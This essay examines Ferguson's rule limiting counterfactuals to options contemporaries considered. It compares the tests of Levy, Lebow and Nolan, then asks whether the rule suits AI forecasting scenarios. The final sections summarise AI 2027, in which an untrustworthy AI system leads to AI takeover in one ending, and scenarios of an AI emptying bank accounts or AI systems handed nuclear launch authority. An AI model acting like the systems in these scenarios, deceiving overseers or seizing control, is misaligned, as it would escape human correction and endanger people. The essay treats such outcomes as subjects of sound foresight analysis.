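In 2017 Ferguson made the same accusation against Evans, who had written that historians like to "pile up causes until events are overdetermined". Evans meant that an event has so many causes that it would still have happened if one of them had failed. Ferguson thinks this is the most common mistake historians make about wars, revolutions and epidemics. These are rare events with enormous effects, and he sees no reason why their causes must be equally large. He adds that historians pile up causes after the event because it makes a satisfying story.

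Ferguson also reminds Evans that he wrote, in *The Coming of the Third Reich*, that the triumph of Nazism was "far from a foregone conclusion" until the early months of 1933. The two statements are easier to reconcile than Ferguson allows. Sunstein reports that Evans thinks Weimar democracy was essentially doomed by the early 1930s, but that this doesn't explain exactly when or in what form the Nazis triumphed. Evans accepts that the army might have taken power instead, with the Nazis only lending support. So he believes the end of democracy had more than enough causes, but Hitler's dictatorship did not. As with the shots on the Paris boulevards in 1848, the answer depends on which event the historian is asking about.

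An event can also be overdetermined without being certain. Imagine a republic facing three separate threats, each with a 60 per cent chance of destroying it regardless of the others. Its chance of surviving is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent. If a historian imagines one wise decision that removes a threat, the chance rises only to 16 per cent, so a scenario in which that decision saves the republic will usually be wrong.

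This is the best part of Evans's case. He complains that the word "determinism" covers too much, from the claim that social and economic forces dictate a particular direction to the much weaker claim that people had few options. He wants historians to work out how chance operates in a context that limits its effects. Sunstein, who disagrees with much of the book, gives the example of a climate treaty. If Gore had become president in 2001, China and other developing countries, long unenthusiastic about a treaty, would have remained so, and the US Senate would probably still not have ratified one without them.

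Still, Evans needs counterfactuals to make this case. He says historians rank some causes as primary and others as secondary. In *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning*, the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argues that considering alternatives to what happened helps us judge how much each factor mattered. Evans can't know that a cause was superfluous without asking what would have happened without it. He thinks a simple factual narrative of the battle of Sadowa, where Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, is enough to show the role of chance, but it shows this only to a reader who can see how the battle might have gone the other way.

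Ferguson is therefore right that Evans relies on counterfactuals, but wrong to treat him as a determinist in any strong sense. Evans believes in chance but thinks it usually matters less than Ferguson supposes. Neither can settle in general how much chance matters, because some events would have happened even without several of their causes, while others needed every one.

Evans even comes close to Ferguson's rule when he argues with the historian John Charmley, who claimed that a compromise peace with Germany would have saved the British Empire. According to Sunstein, Evans replies that in 1940 Churchill warned his war cabinet that Britain might become "a slave state", and that Churchill's view at the time is a better basis for speculation than Charmley's. Churchill may well have been right, but he was also trying to persuade his colleagues to fight on, so his warning may not reflect what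 peace would have brought.

### What people expected and what was probable

Ferguson turns this way of arguing into a principle. He says that by keeping to plausible alternatives, historians replace "the enigma of 'chance'" with the calculation of probabilities. He lets them infer those probabilities only from what contemporaries said, so he expects them to work out how likely an alternative was from what contemporaries believed.

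His own remark that people have generally based their predictions on defective theories about God, reason, class or race counts against it. If someone is sure of the future because of a bad theory, his certainty is evidence of how strongly he holds the theory.

The rule can bring determinism back in when contemporaries themselves thought an outcome was inevitable. Lebow says that in 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, believed that a continental war was inevitable and that Germany's chance of winning it shrank every year. A historian who could infer probabilities only from statements like his would have to conclude that peace had almost no chance. Ferguson wanted to stop historians from reading inevitability into the past, but here his rule would make them accept Bethmann Hollweg's belief in it.

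Bethmann Hollweg's belief did make war more likely, since a leader who expects war sooner or later has less reason to avoid it now. Ferguson himself says that belief in determinist theories made all the great conflicts in his book more likely. But this makes the belief one of the causes of the war, not a measure of how likely the war was. If all the customers of a sound bank expect it to fail, they may ruin it by withdrawing their money, even though they were wrong about its accounts.

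Chaos theory makes the difficulty worse. If tiny differences can decide large events, people at the time can't judge the odds well, because they can't see most of those differences. Ferguson quotes the physicist Roger Penrose's suggestion that the most we can do with a chaotic system is to "simulate typical outcomes". Weather forecasters run their simulations from measurements of the atmosphere, and they would do much worse if they could use only what farmers said they expected.

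Ferguson's replies don't answer this version of the charge. He can't say that the rule concerns only starting points, because it relies on somebody's belief to show that the starting point was plausible. Recovering several futures that seemed possible doesn't show that they were possible. Evans's use of Churchill shows only that Ferguson's critics sometimes make the same mistake.

Ferguson could still say that contemporaries' statements are useful evidence because contemporaries, unlike later historians, didn't know the outcome. But a historian who is also allowed other evidence can use Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's fatalism to explain why he took such risks in July 1914, and look at the armies, the alliances and the politics of Vienna and St Petersburg to judge whether war was really coming.

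## What tests do other scholars use instead?

If contemporaries' expectations can't be the only evidence of what was possible, historians need another way to decide which antecedents deserve attention. Levy, Lebow and the philosopher Daniel Nolan have each suggested a test that doesn't require anyone at the time to have thought of the alternative, but they disagree about how realistic it has to be.

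### Levy's eight rules

Levy built on an earlier list by Tetlock and Belkin and arrived at eight rules for anyone writing a counterfactual:

1. Clarity: state the antecedent, the consequent and the causal path between them.
2. Minimal rewrite: change as little of real history as possible.
3. Cotenability: make sure the supporting assumptions agree with the antecedent and with one another.
4. Theory: keep to well-established generalisations.
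5. Historical accuracy: get the conditions at the starting point right.
6. Temporal proximity: keep the consequent close in time to the antecedent.
7. Redirection: consider whether later events would have returned history to its old course.
8. Comparison: test the counterfactual against a rival one.

Most of these rules concern what follows from the change. Levy decides which antecedents to admit mainly by the minimal-rewrite rule, which he treats as a matter of degree. In his view, a counterfactual is better the more likely its antecedent was beforehand and the less likely the real outcome was. A victory for Al Gore in the 2000 election does well by this standard because a few disputed ballots in Florida would have been enough to elect him. So does a Persian victory at Salamis, since the Persians greatly outnumbered the Greeks.

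Levy judges a counterfactual by how much of the world would have to change for it to be true, and a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 does badly on this test. A historian might claim that it would have prevented the cold war, but Levy objects that whatever had made the country democratic would have changed a great deal else, so nobody could say that democracy had made the difference. Ferguson's rule may be more generous here. Many Russians wanted a democracy in 1917 and left records saying so, and on a broad reading of the rule a historian could start from their hopes. Those records don't help on Levy's test, because they don't reduce how much would have had to change.

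Cotenability excludes some antecedents too. Robert Fogel supposed that Americans without railways would have developed the motor car sooner. The social theorist Jon Elster replied that people with the technology to build cars could have built railways as well, so Fogel's scenario is contradictory. Ferguson objected that Americans hardly ever debated whether to have railways, but Elster's objection would stand even if they had. Levy adds that laws or political pressure might conceivably have kept out railways but not cars, in which case the antecedent would need a political explanation.

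Levy judges leaders' options by the same minimal-rewrite test as other counterfactuals. The closer a government came to choosing differently, the smaller the change to history. He also accepts options that leaders overlooked only because of something minor, such as a lost message.

He uses game theory to explain where he draws the line. A game-theoretic model lists the choices open to each side and what each side gains from every combination. The players are in equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing only his own choice. Suppose that two governments must each decide whether to mobilise, and that they value the results like this:

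| | B holds back | B mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A mobilises | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If both governments mobilise, neither wants to hold back alone, since its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. If both hold back, neither wants to mobilise alone, since its payoff would fall from 3 to 2. The game therefore has two equilibria. If both governments actually mobilised, Levy would accept a counterfactual in which both held back, but not one in which A held back alone, because A would have had a good reason to mobilise.

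This test is useful because it makes the historian explain why a leader might have acted differently. Oddly, the acceptable counterfactual changes what two governments did, while the unacceptable one changes what only one did, so a "minimal" rewrite need not be the one with the fewest changes. The answer is only as reliable as the numbers in the table, which a historian has to estimate from the usual evidence about what each government wanted.

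Schroeder, the historian whose interest in overlooked options Levy shares, doubts that small changes can explain much. He says a major counterfactual changes too much to help us understand what happened, and a minor one changes too little. In his own work on 1914, he asks what would have had to be different for Europe to avoid the war, and concludes that the necessary changes were too many and too difficult. This method needs no rule for admitting antecedents, because the historian considers all the changes that peace would have required and judges how hard they would have been to bring about. Levy accepts the method as equally valid, but he answers Schroeder's doubt about small changes by citing the assassination of the archduke and the American election of 2000 as small events with large consequences.

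### Ferguson's objection to the rule about theory

Ferguson found most of Levy's rules useful. Apart from defending his own insistence on records, he disagreed only with the rule requiring consistency with well-established generalisations. In the forum with Elman and colleagues, he said he knew of several theoretical generalisations in history but no well-established ones, so this rule "had better be struck out".

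Elman points out that Levy says much the same about international relations, where he finds few well-established laws and many contested theories. Levy accepts generalisations that hold only under particular conditions. He wants some theory because nobody can observe an alternative world, and he thinks that without theory an author could claim anything would have followed.

Lebow is closer to Ferguson on this point. He asks only that authors say which theories and assumptions they rely on. He also argues that theory is a poor source of antecedents, because the most believable changes to the past are events such as illnesses, assassinations and undelivered messages, which no theory of politics predicts. That seems right, but Levy's rule still applies to what follows the change. Ferguson's scenario for 1914 depends on some general idea of how a victorious Germany would have treated its neighbours.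 If no generalisation about victorious powers is well established, that is a reason to be less confident about the customs union.

### How could the change have come about?

Lebow has eight criteria for plausible-world counterfactuals, those meant to be realistic. Like Levy, he asks for clarity, logical consistency, few changes to real history, and attention to later events that might undo the result. He also asks for consistency with theory in the weaker sense just described. In the other three, he warns that whatever has to change to make the antecedent possible must not undercut it, that a long chain of steps is always improbable, and that one change will usually cause others.

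For Lebow, an antecedent is admissible if something in the situation could have brought it about. Some historians have argued that prompt public health measures would have saved many lives during the Black Death. Lebow replies that Europeans would first have had to believe that human action could affect the spread of disease, and their rulers would have needed the authority to restrict travel and trade against the wishes of merchants and the wealthy. He rejects the antecedent because neither condition was realistic. Ferguson's rule would probably exclude it too, since people who didn't think they could stop a plague were unlikely to consider plans for doing so. But under that rule, a physician's written plan for quarantine would have made the antecedent admissible even if no one had the power to carry it out.

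Lebow thinks the kind of change matters more than the number, so several small, realistic changes can be better than one unrealistic change. Under his criteria, whether a counterfactual is acceptable also depends on what the historian wants to know. His example is Richard Nixon, who lost the 1960 election by a tiny margin. A Nixon presidency is therefore easy to imagine, and it works well for a question about the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. But it is useless for asking whether Nixon, who was more hawkish than Kennedy, would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A more hawkish president would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the invasion, and if Castro had fallen, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

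Lebow says his criteria help scholars weed out poor counterfactuals, but he doesn't claim they can prove one right. He doesn't apply most of them to miracle counterfactuals, which he judges by whether they make people think about something they would otherwise have missed. For example, researchers could study whether strict divorce laws hold families together by imagining a country that had abolished divorce. No American state is likely to do that, but researchers might still learn something by working out the consequences. Epidemiologists do something similar when they assume an unrealistic infection rate for a virus to see which treatments would matter most.

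Scholars who test theories about structures, such as the balance of power between states, can hardly avoid miracle counterfactuals. One theory holds that wars tend to come when a rising power overtakes a declining one. To test it on the nineteenth century, a researcher might imagine Britain declining faster relative to Germany. That would take a different economy and perhaps different results in several wars, not just a stray bullet or a lost letter. Levy also accepts miracle counterfactuals for this purpose. He rejects a democratic Soviet Union as a way to explain the cold war, but says it could still help someone explore a theory about rivalry between two great powers.

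### Nolan's wider range of alternatives

In *The Possibilities of History*, Nolan starts with a much broader category, counting any description of events that differs from actual history as a historical alternative, even if the events could never have happened. He then narrows this to alternatives that were possible, then to those that match the real past up to some point of departure, and then to those that were feasible. He treats feasibility as a matter of degree.

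In 1941 the leading Nazi Rudolf Hess flew to Britain to propose an arrangement against the Soviet Union. Nolan thinks Hess had only a remote chance of success. An anti-communist pact between Britain and Germany in 1936 also seems remote to him, though perhaps less so, and he expects historians to disagree about it. They can learn from comparing the two, because to explain why Hess had so little chance, they must explain what had changed since the 1930s. Ferguson's rule treats Hess's plan the same as an option that nearly succeeded, because Hess considered it and there are records of it.

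Nolan also finds a use for alternatives that were not feasible. Scholars have dated the prophet Zoroaster anywhere from the eighteenth to the sixth century BC. Those whose dates are off by several centuries are probably defending a past that could not have happened, but historians have to consider wrong dates to find the right one. Similarly, explaining why large-scale farming began in Mesopotamia and not in Japan may require showing that it wasn't feasible in Japan at the time. Nobody in Mesopotamia or Japan left a written record of the choice.

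Nolan accepts almost any counterfactual for some purpose, though he thinks feasible alternatives are the most useful to historians. He agrees with Evans that long, detailed alternative histories are marginal to good historical work. He doesn't offer a method for measuring feasibility, so historians who disagree about whether Britain could have made a pact with Hitler still have to argue from the evidence.

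The French historians Quentin Deluermoz and Pierre Singaravélou, whose book appeared in English as *A Past of Possibilities* (2021), study what people in the past hoped for, feared or expected that never came about. This is closer to Ferguson's argument from recorded thought than anything in Levy or Lebow. For this purpose, an antecedent has to have mattered to somebody, so a historian has good reason to insist on evidence that it did, but it needn't have been likely. A rebel's hope for a republic helps to explain why he built a barricade even if the rebellion never had a chance.

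### Records as evidence

These positions suggest a compromise in which a record that people considered an alternative is strong evidence that it was plausible, but not a requirement. Levy comes close to this when he says that documents sometimes show what leaders intended to do if circumstances changed, and that historians should read them critically. Lebow would use the careers and commitments of Gorbachev's rivals as evidence in the same way.

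The imaginary list of a hundred alternatives, of which twenty were open, shows how much a record might be worth. Records survived for eight of the twenty open alternatives, or 40 per cent, but for only four of the eighty that were not open, or 5 per cent. A record was therefore eight times as common among the open alternatives. To find the odds that an alternative with a record was open, multiply the odds before looking for one (20 to 80, or 0.25) by eight:

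0.25 × (0.40 ÷ 0.05) = 2

Odds of two to one are the same as a chance of 67 per cent. An alternative without a record is a different matter, because 60 per cent of the open alternatives and 95 per cent of the others had none:

0.25 × (0.60 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.16

Finding a record raises the chance that an alternative was open from 20 per cent to 67 per cent, but finding none lowers it only to 14 per cent. These numbers are invented, but such lopsided results will be common wherever people left most of their real alternatives unrecorded. With accidents, a missing record means almost nothing, because hardly anyone would have written down the possibility, whether it was likely or not.

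How much a record matters also depends on the historian's purpose. It matters most when he wants to explain a decision, because the options a minister had in mind are part of why he chose as he did. In his reply to Levy, Ferguson draws a related distinction between political scientists, who use counterfactuals to explore how societies work, and historians, who use them to gain insight into the past. His rule suits the historian's purpose, as he describes it, much better than the political scientist's.

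A record that contemporaries considered an alternative matters less when the historian wants to judge a decision. Levy compares such judgments with the legal question of what a reasonable person would have done. If a government ignored an obvious danger, the lack of any record that it considered a precaution may be the main evidence against it. When the counterfactual concerns a death or a change in the wind, the historian needs evidence of how close events came to going the other way. Counterfactuals used for a theory about structures don't require a record of what contemporaries considered.

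A graded judgement leaves the decision to the historian, whereas Ferguson wanted a rule that a defender and a critic of the Kaiser could both apply and get the same result. But his own rule doesn't achieve this either, as long as historians can disagree about whose thoughts count. Levy requires historians to compare rival counterfactuals, so that anyone who has chosen the most convenient one at least has to defend it against another.

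### Four antecedents compared

The table applies these tests to four antecedents. Levy, Lebow and Nolan don't discuss every case, so some entries are what their tests imply. The overlooked option is Ferguson's suggestion that Ludendorff should have sought an armistice in April 1918.

| Antecedent | Ferguson's rule | Levy | Lebow | Nolan | How much a record matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain neutral in 1914 | Admits it | Admits it: ministers seriously weighed it | Admits the choice but disputes the distant results | Feasible | A great deal, for explaining the cabinet's decision |
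| Franz Ferdinand survives | Admits it only on the broad reading | Admits it as an excellent minimal rewrite | Admits it as a near miss | Feasible | Very little |
| Ludendorff seeks an armistice in April 1918 | Excludes it | Depends on why he overlooked it | Depends on what could have led him to it | Depends on how feasible it was | More for explaining his conduct than for judging it |
| No nuclear weapons in Europe after 1945 | Excludes it, unless plans for abolition count | Admits it only to explore a theory | Admits it only as a miracle counterfactual | Remote, but may be useful | Not at all, for testing a theory |

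The tests agree most about British neutrality, which is also the case with the best records, and least about asking for an armistice, the option that Ludendorff overlooked. If he overlooked it because a report never reached him, Levy would allow the counterfactual. If he was so set on victory that he would have refused any armistice, imagining that he asked for one means imagining a different Ludendorff. His papers may not show which explanation is right, in which case nobody knows how open the option was.

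Levy and Lebow both accept the archduke's survival as a starting point but disagree about what would have followed. Lebow argues that by 1917 the growth of Russian power would have forced the German army to give up the Schlieffen Plan and adopt a defensive strategy, making war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen this and had every reason to fight before it happened, so he thinks war would very likely have come anyway. The archduke's survival is plausible without any record that contemporaries considered it, but the dispute about its consequences depends on what German leaders feared and intended. Contemporaries' statements are good evidence of that, so a historian may need them more for the later steps of a scenario than for its starting point.

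Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to classify. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have placed atomic energy under international control and eventually eliminated the weapons. On the broad reading, Ferguson's rule might therefore admit a Europe without nuclear weapons, although Lebow says that the rule excludes all miracle counterfactuals. But John Mueller's argument about the cold war requires a world in which nuclear weapons played no part from the start, and the Baruch Plan doesn't make that world any more realistic.

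Mueller can still use a world without nuclear weapons to ask whether the weapons kept the peace, provided that he works out what else would have been different. Lebow criticises him for assuming that the Cuban missile crisis would still have happened. Khrushchev sent the missiles to deter an American invasion of Cuba, and missiles with conventional warheads could not have done that and might even have provoked an invasion. Without nuclear weapons he would have had no reason to send missiles, and Lebow thinks nobody can predict how relations between the superpowers would have developed after 1962.

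## Should AI scenarios keep to options that decision-makers are visibly considering?

Ferguson proposed his rule because historians can imagine any number of alternative pasts, and people who write about the future have the same problem. A scenario is a step-by-step account of how the future might go, offered as possible but not necessarily as a forecast. Some AI scenarios end with AI systems taking control from humans, and a reader who finds that far-fetched may want a reason to leave it out. A rule modelled on Ferguson's would limit scenarios to the options that governments and AI companies are visibly considering.

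No published work appears to apply Ferguson's rule to AI scenarios, but some futures researchers have applied it to scenarios in general. Their arguments can be combined with strategists' writing on surprise attacks and criticism of particular AI scenarios.

### Ferguson's rule in futures research

In *A History of the Future*, Staley (2002) thought that historians' methods for working out alternative pasts would also work for alternative futures, and he quoted Ferguson's rule as a suggested way to decide which alternatives are plausible. Alix Green wrote in 2012 that Ferguson's approach makes counterfactuals and scenarios "ontologically similar". On this view, both are possibilities that somebody has thought of.

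Veli Virmajoki, of the Finland Futures Research Centre, describes both positions and rejects them in *Counterfactual histories and possible futures* (Futures of Science, 2020). At the end of the nineteenth century, he says, people expected physics to improve piece by piece and did not think fundamental changes plausible. They came anyway, so the rule would have gone wrong in both directions. In a later post, *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* (Futures of Science, 2023), he calls Ferguson's criterion "obviously false".

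Ferguson could answer that his rule was meant for decisions, not for physical facts such as gravity bending light. That defense would work for most political history. But an AI scenario has to cover both what people will choose and what their machines will turn out to be able to do, and the second is much more like a fact that physicists in 1890 had yet to discover than like a political decision.

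Virmajoki's other objection is that people's ideas about the future range from hunches to systematic analysis, and somebody has to decide which deserve attention. That requires a standard for good analysis. Once we have the standard, we can apply it directly to our own scenarios without knowing who else has thought of them. *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future* (Virmajoki, 2022) examines how far anyone can conceive of future possibilities. Scenario writers already leave out whatever they can't imagine, and Ferguson's rule would make them also leave out whatever officials haven't imagined.

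Ferguson hasn't kept to his own rule when writing about AI. In a column for The Free Press, he said he would take science fiction as his guide, having declared history "pretty much dead" in his previous column. He imagined an AI model running amok and emptying the accounts of a medium-sized bank, or escalating a cyberwar between the superpowers into a third world war. A column isn't a statement of method, but these scenarios were not options that bankers or generals were considering.

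In his more sober working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, both constrained only by financial and physical limits. If he is right, a list of the options that officials are discussing would leave out much of what will decide the outcome.

### What changes when the alternatives lie ahead

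Historians usually have better access to a government's deliberations than its contemporaries had. A journalist in London on 31 July 1914 could not read Harcourt's pencilled notes or Asquith's private letters. Writing a scenario from ministers' public statements, he would have known far less about their options than Ferguson did eighty years later. Anyone writing about AI today is in the journalist's position, because the most important discussions may be private and the public ones may be strategic. A company has reasons to announce that it would pause for safety, or that it never would, whatever its directors are considering. Historians can eventually compare the public statement with the private papers, as Young did with Aitken's story of the coalition.

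The rule also assumes a record from about the time of the decision. In 1912, British ministers could not have considered whether to stay neutral after Austria's ultimatum of July 1914. A scenario written in 2025 may likewise include a decision in 2027, made by people who will know things that nobody knows yet and who may not be in office now. There is no record of what they considered. Today's officials can say what they would do, but that is only a forecast. Ferguson's rule, as he meant it, could therefore apply to the first step or two of a scenario but not to the rest.

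Historians can use contemporary records to guard against hindsight bias because the people who wrote them didn't know the outcome. A scenario writer doesn't know the outcome either, so he doesn't need this safeguard, but he also lacks the advantages of hindsight. Virmajoki points out that we can now correct the theories people held in the past and combine what we know of both sides' plans, which Kennedy couldn't do during the Cuban missile crisis.

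Scenarios are prone to biases other than hindsight. According to Lebow, people are strongly inclined to see the future as more contingent than the past, so a scenario writer may overestimate how much is possible. Officials may instead consider too few possibilities. Johnson's (2022) *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* uses the term "official future" for the assumptions and received wisdom on which bureaucracies base their decisions. Johnson says that the official future of the cold war survived despite signs that it might be wrong, such as declining Soviet productivity. Scenario writers limited to what officials were considering would have trouble describing any other future.

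A published AI scenario can add to the options that decision-makers consider, whereas nothing Ferguson wrote in 1997 could give Asquith another choice in 1914. If an official today reads a story in which the president closes down the smaller AI companies, and then raises the idea at a meeting, the government has considered that option. A scenario could therefore break the rule when it is published and satisfy it a few days later.

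Johnson welcomes this kind of influence. He would judge scenarios about the future more by whether they change policymakers' views, and perhaps their behavior, than by whether they come true. But a vivid story can also mislead. Lebow describes an experiment in which people read accounts of how psychiatric patients' lives might go after therapy. They rated those outcomes as more likely than people who hadn't read the accounts did, even when the researchers told everybody that the stories were entirely hypothetical. A vivid story about an AI race might similarly convince two governments that the race is unavoidable, and each might then speed up for fear of the other.

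Finally, an AI scenario can include events that nobody decided on. Developers often discover what a system can do only after training it, and it may then act in ways they neither chose nor wanted. They can consider this danger, just as people in Sarajevo could consider an attack on the archduke, but it is not a policy they can adopt. Accidents are therefore a bigger problem for Ferguson's rule in AI scenarios than in history, because AI scenarios are often about such events.

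### Which of Ferguson's reasons survive

Ferguson reminded Griffiths that people in the past had several futures in mind, which is a good reason to consult documents about 1914. Scenario writers don't need documents to recover that sense of uncertainty, because they are already uncertain about their own future.

Only the general point of his argument from causes still holds, that a judgement of probability needs evidence. Requiring that evidence to be contemporaries' statements makes even less sense for AI than for a besieged town, because writers can look at tests of existing systems, company spending and the supply of computer chips, and can repeat some of the tests if they don't trust them.

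The best remaining reason for keeping to such options is that people can't choose an option that has never occurred to them. If a scenario has a minister do something next month that no minister is known to have discussed, its author should explain how he gets the idea. This matters less the further ahead the decision is, because in five years a government can learn a great deal or lose an election.

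Ferguson's complaint that there are too many alternatives also applies to AI scenarios. If a scenario contains six decisions and each could go five ways, there are 15,625 possible stories. If only two options at each decision are on record, there are 64. A planning staff could sort 64 stories into a few groups and study those, but no staff could study 15,625.

### The case for a limit

Peter Scoblic, a writer on strategic foresight, supports limiting scenarios, though not specifically to options that decision-makers are visibly considering. In Mechanical Dolphin's interview *The Only Winning Move* (2020), he recalls the 1950s belief that careful enough modelling could make the future known. He says some scenario planners now make the opposite mistake and treat the future as unconstrained and entirely unknowable.

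Johnson suggests three constraints, none of which depends on what officials have considered. A scenario should rest on tested theories or clear criteria, stay within current science, and start mostly from conditions that already exist or soon will. He borrows a list of relatively certain things from the scenario planner Peter Schwartz, including slow changes such as those in population, fixed schedules such as elections, and technologies still in development. Starting from these rules out many fanciful scenarios.

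Limiting scenarios to options under consideration could also keep them useful to decision-makers. A minister weighing two policies will learn more from a scenario about one of them than from a scenario about a policy he would never adopt. But a scenario's usefulness to him depends on whether it concerns something he has the power to do, and he may have powers he hasn't thought of using.

Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers would fail when the date changed. Lebow reports that New York City officials were confident there would be no widespread breakdown, but they still tested how their agencies would respond to one and gathered useful information. They didn't need to think a breakdown likely, because they were testing what they would do if one happened.

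Virmajoki's later post gives a philosophical reason for treating such exercises separately. When we ask what would follow from a change, we may stipulate the change without explaining how it could have come about. He is writing about causes in the past, but planners do much the same when they ask what a hospital would do if the power failed. Evidence about how likely a power failure is helps them decide how much to spend on generators. A rule about plausibility therefore matters much more for a scenario offered as a guide to what may happen than for one that only tests a plan.

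### Pearl Harbor and the unfamiliar

The economist Thomas Schelling warned against keeping to familiar options in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, long passages of which appear in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He said that the American government had seldom been more expectant than in December 1941, but was so busy with the "obvious" Japanese moves that it failed to guard against the one Japan made. He thought planners often mistake unfamiliar dangers for unlikely ones. "The contingency we have not considered seriously looks strange", he wrote. People then think it improbable because it looks strange, and so they still don't consider it.

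Limiting AI scenarios to options that decision-makers are visibly considering would be circular. The scenarios would leave out an option because officials hadn't considered it, and officials who relied on the scenarios would then be likely to keep overlooking it.

Schelling also explained why the list of familiar dangers tends to be short. Influential planners also have to manage alliances, bargain with the other armed services and ask for money, which seems to require a few vivid, oversimplified dangers. The dangers on record may therefore be the ones that were most useful in budget hearings.

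Pearl Harbor is consistent with Ferguson's rule, since historians can show that the Japanese had considered attacking it. But it counts against applying the rule to scenarios about the future, because people can be threatened by a plan they can't see, as Washington was by Tokyo's.

The Americans had also misjudged a policy they knew well. Japan opened the war by attacking bases that were supposed to deter it, and Schelling remarked that a fine deterrent can make "a superb target". Officials had certainly considered keeping a fleet in Hawaii, but they had given too little thought to the attack it might invite. Limiting scenarios to the options they were considering would not have helped them foresee that consequence.

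In 2004, the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 likewise concluded that the most important failure was one of imagination. Yet SKMurphy recalls that Tom Clancy's novel *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with a jumbo jet crashing into the Capitol, which was probably the target of United Flight 93. A rule allowing any idea that had appeared in print would have allowed this one, but also the plot of every other thriller, so planners would still have needed a reason to pick it out. The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center had at least shown that terrorists were willing to attack that building.

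Flight 93 also shows how quickly people's options can change. After learning that hijackers had crashed other planes that morning, its passengers and crew fought back, contrary to all the earlier advice about hijackings. An author who had kept to that advice would have had them sit still. A scenario's characters have to be able to respond to earlier events in the story, even in ways nobody in the real world has yet had a reason to consider.

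The political scientist Steven Weber made the general case for imaginative scenarios in "Counterfactuals, Past and Future", an essay in Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). As Johnson explains the idea, a writer follows real history up to a chosen moment and then changes something. Everything after that moment is an imaginary future, whether the moment is in 1914 or next year. Weber therefore called a scenario a "counterfactual history of the future".

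Johnson offers his three constraints as an answer to the obvious objection that history limits a writer who starts in 1914, while a writer who starts next year can invent anything. Following Weber, he also argues that it is prudent to prepare for unlikely events when evidence is scarce and a single failure would be intolerable, as with nuclear war.

Comparing expected losses supports including possibilities that decision-makers are not visibly considering. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 lives and a 50 per cent chance of losing 20 both have an expected loss of ten lives. A planner who ignores the first danger because nobody in power is discussing it ignores half of the combined expected loss.

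Johnson's own scenarios suggest what disciplined imagination might produce. In one, an unknown group attacks American and Chinese early-warning satellites during a conflict in the South China Sea, and each country blames the other. The United States raises its nuclear alert and sends malware into China's conventional command network, and the malware accidentally disables part of the nuclear one. China's leaders fear they are about to lose control of their weapons, so they give launch authority to AI-powered decision-support systems. China then fires nuclear missiles at American bases on Guam.

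The leaders in this story make a series of small choices under false beliefs, and an accident makes things worse. None of them chooses between peace and nuclear war as Asquith's ministers chose between neutrality and intervention. Johnson requires the technology to be in use or under development and deliberately gives no probabilities. But he says that his scenarios support the hypothesis that new technology makes nuclear escalation more likely. That claim is too strong, because an invented story can show that a chain of events is coherent but can't provide evidence that it is likely.

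### How *AI 2027* was written

The best-known AI scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more in a decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and tells one step-by-step story of how that might happen. According to Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on safety at OpenAI, and his 2021 prediction of what AI could do by 2026 proved "shockingly accurate".

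In the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the authors call the story their best guess, based on extrapolated trends, war games and comments from experts. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about twenty-five tabletop exercises, war games in which players take the parts of governments, companies and other actors and say what they would do as events unfold.

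Scenario authors have no records of future decisions, but war games partly make up for this by letting them watch people act out a decision and note the options they raise. The players aren't the officials who will decide, and they lose nothing if they are wrong. Still, their behaviour is probably better evidence than an author's unaided guess.

The story concerns a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses AI systems to speed up its own research. By October 2027 there are signs that its newest system can't be trusted, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee. In one ending the committee votes to keep using the system and AI systems eventually take over, while in the other it votes to slow down and people keep control. Orban's blog post *AI 2027* describes the split as the moment when a handful of people decide that caution is better than racing ahead and trusting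 the AIs.

The vote looks a lot like the British cabinet's choice in 1914, with a small group divided between two options that both have supporters. Whether to slow down AI development was already a familiar question by 2025, so the vote is one of the easiest parts of the story to reconcile with a limit like Ferguson's. The steps leading the committee to the vote are harder to reconcile.

The post *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’* doubts that 10 per cent of Americans will think of an AI as a close friend as soon as the scenario predicts. Its author has never seen the White House notice a problem, devise a plan, assemble ten people and hold a committee vote within a month. The post also questions a step in the slowdown ending, in which the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over industry, to shut down five trailing companies' advanced projects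 and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Nationalisation is rare in modern American history, and many officials might expect more breakthroughs from several companies than from one.

These are sensible doubts, but a record of what officials are considering would settle few of them. A memorandum proposing an oversight committee wouldn't show that the White House could create one in a month. A memorandum about using the Defense Production Act in this way would help more, since it would show that somebody in government had thought of it, but it would leave open whether the president would agree.

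In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected to the technical forecasts. He seriously doubted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could improve as much in the second half of 2025 as forecast. His broader complaint was that the forecasters had ignored the field's history of broken promises. In 2012 people were told that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, but when he wrote, such cars were operating in about ten of the world's 20,000 cities.

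Marcus's example of driverless cars for everyone counts against limiting scenarios to what decision-makers are considering. That scenario would have passed easily, because the companies building the cars were considering it and saying so. Executives talk a great deal about the products they hope to sell but don't like to discuss accidents, so a limit based on their statements might allow scenarios about products that no company can deliver and exclude scenarios about accidents.

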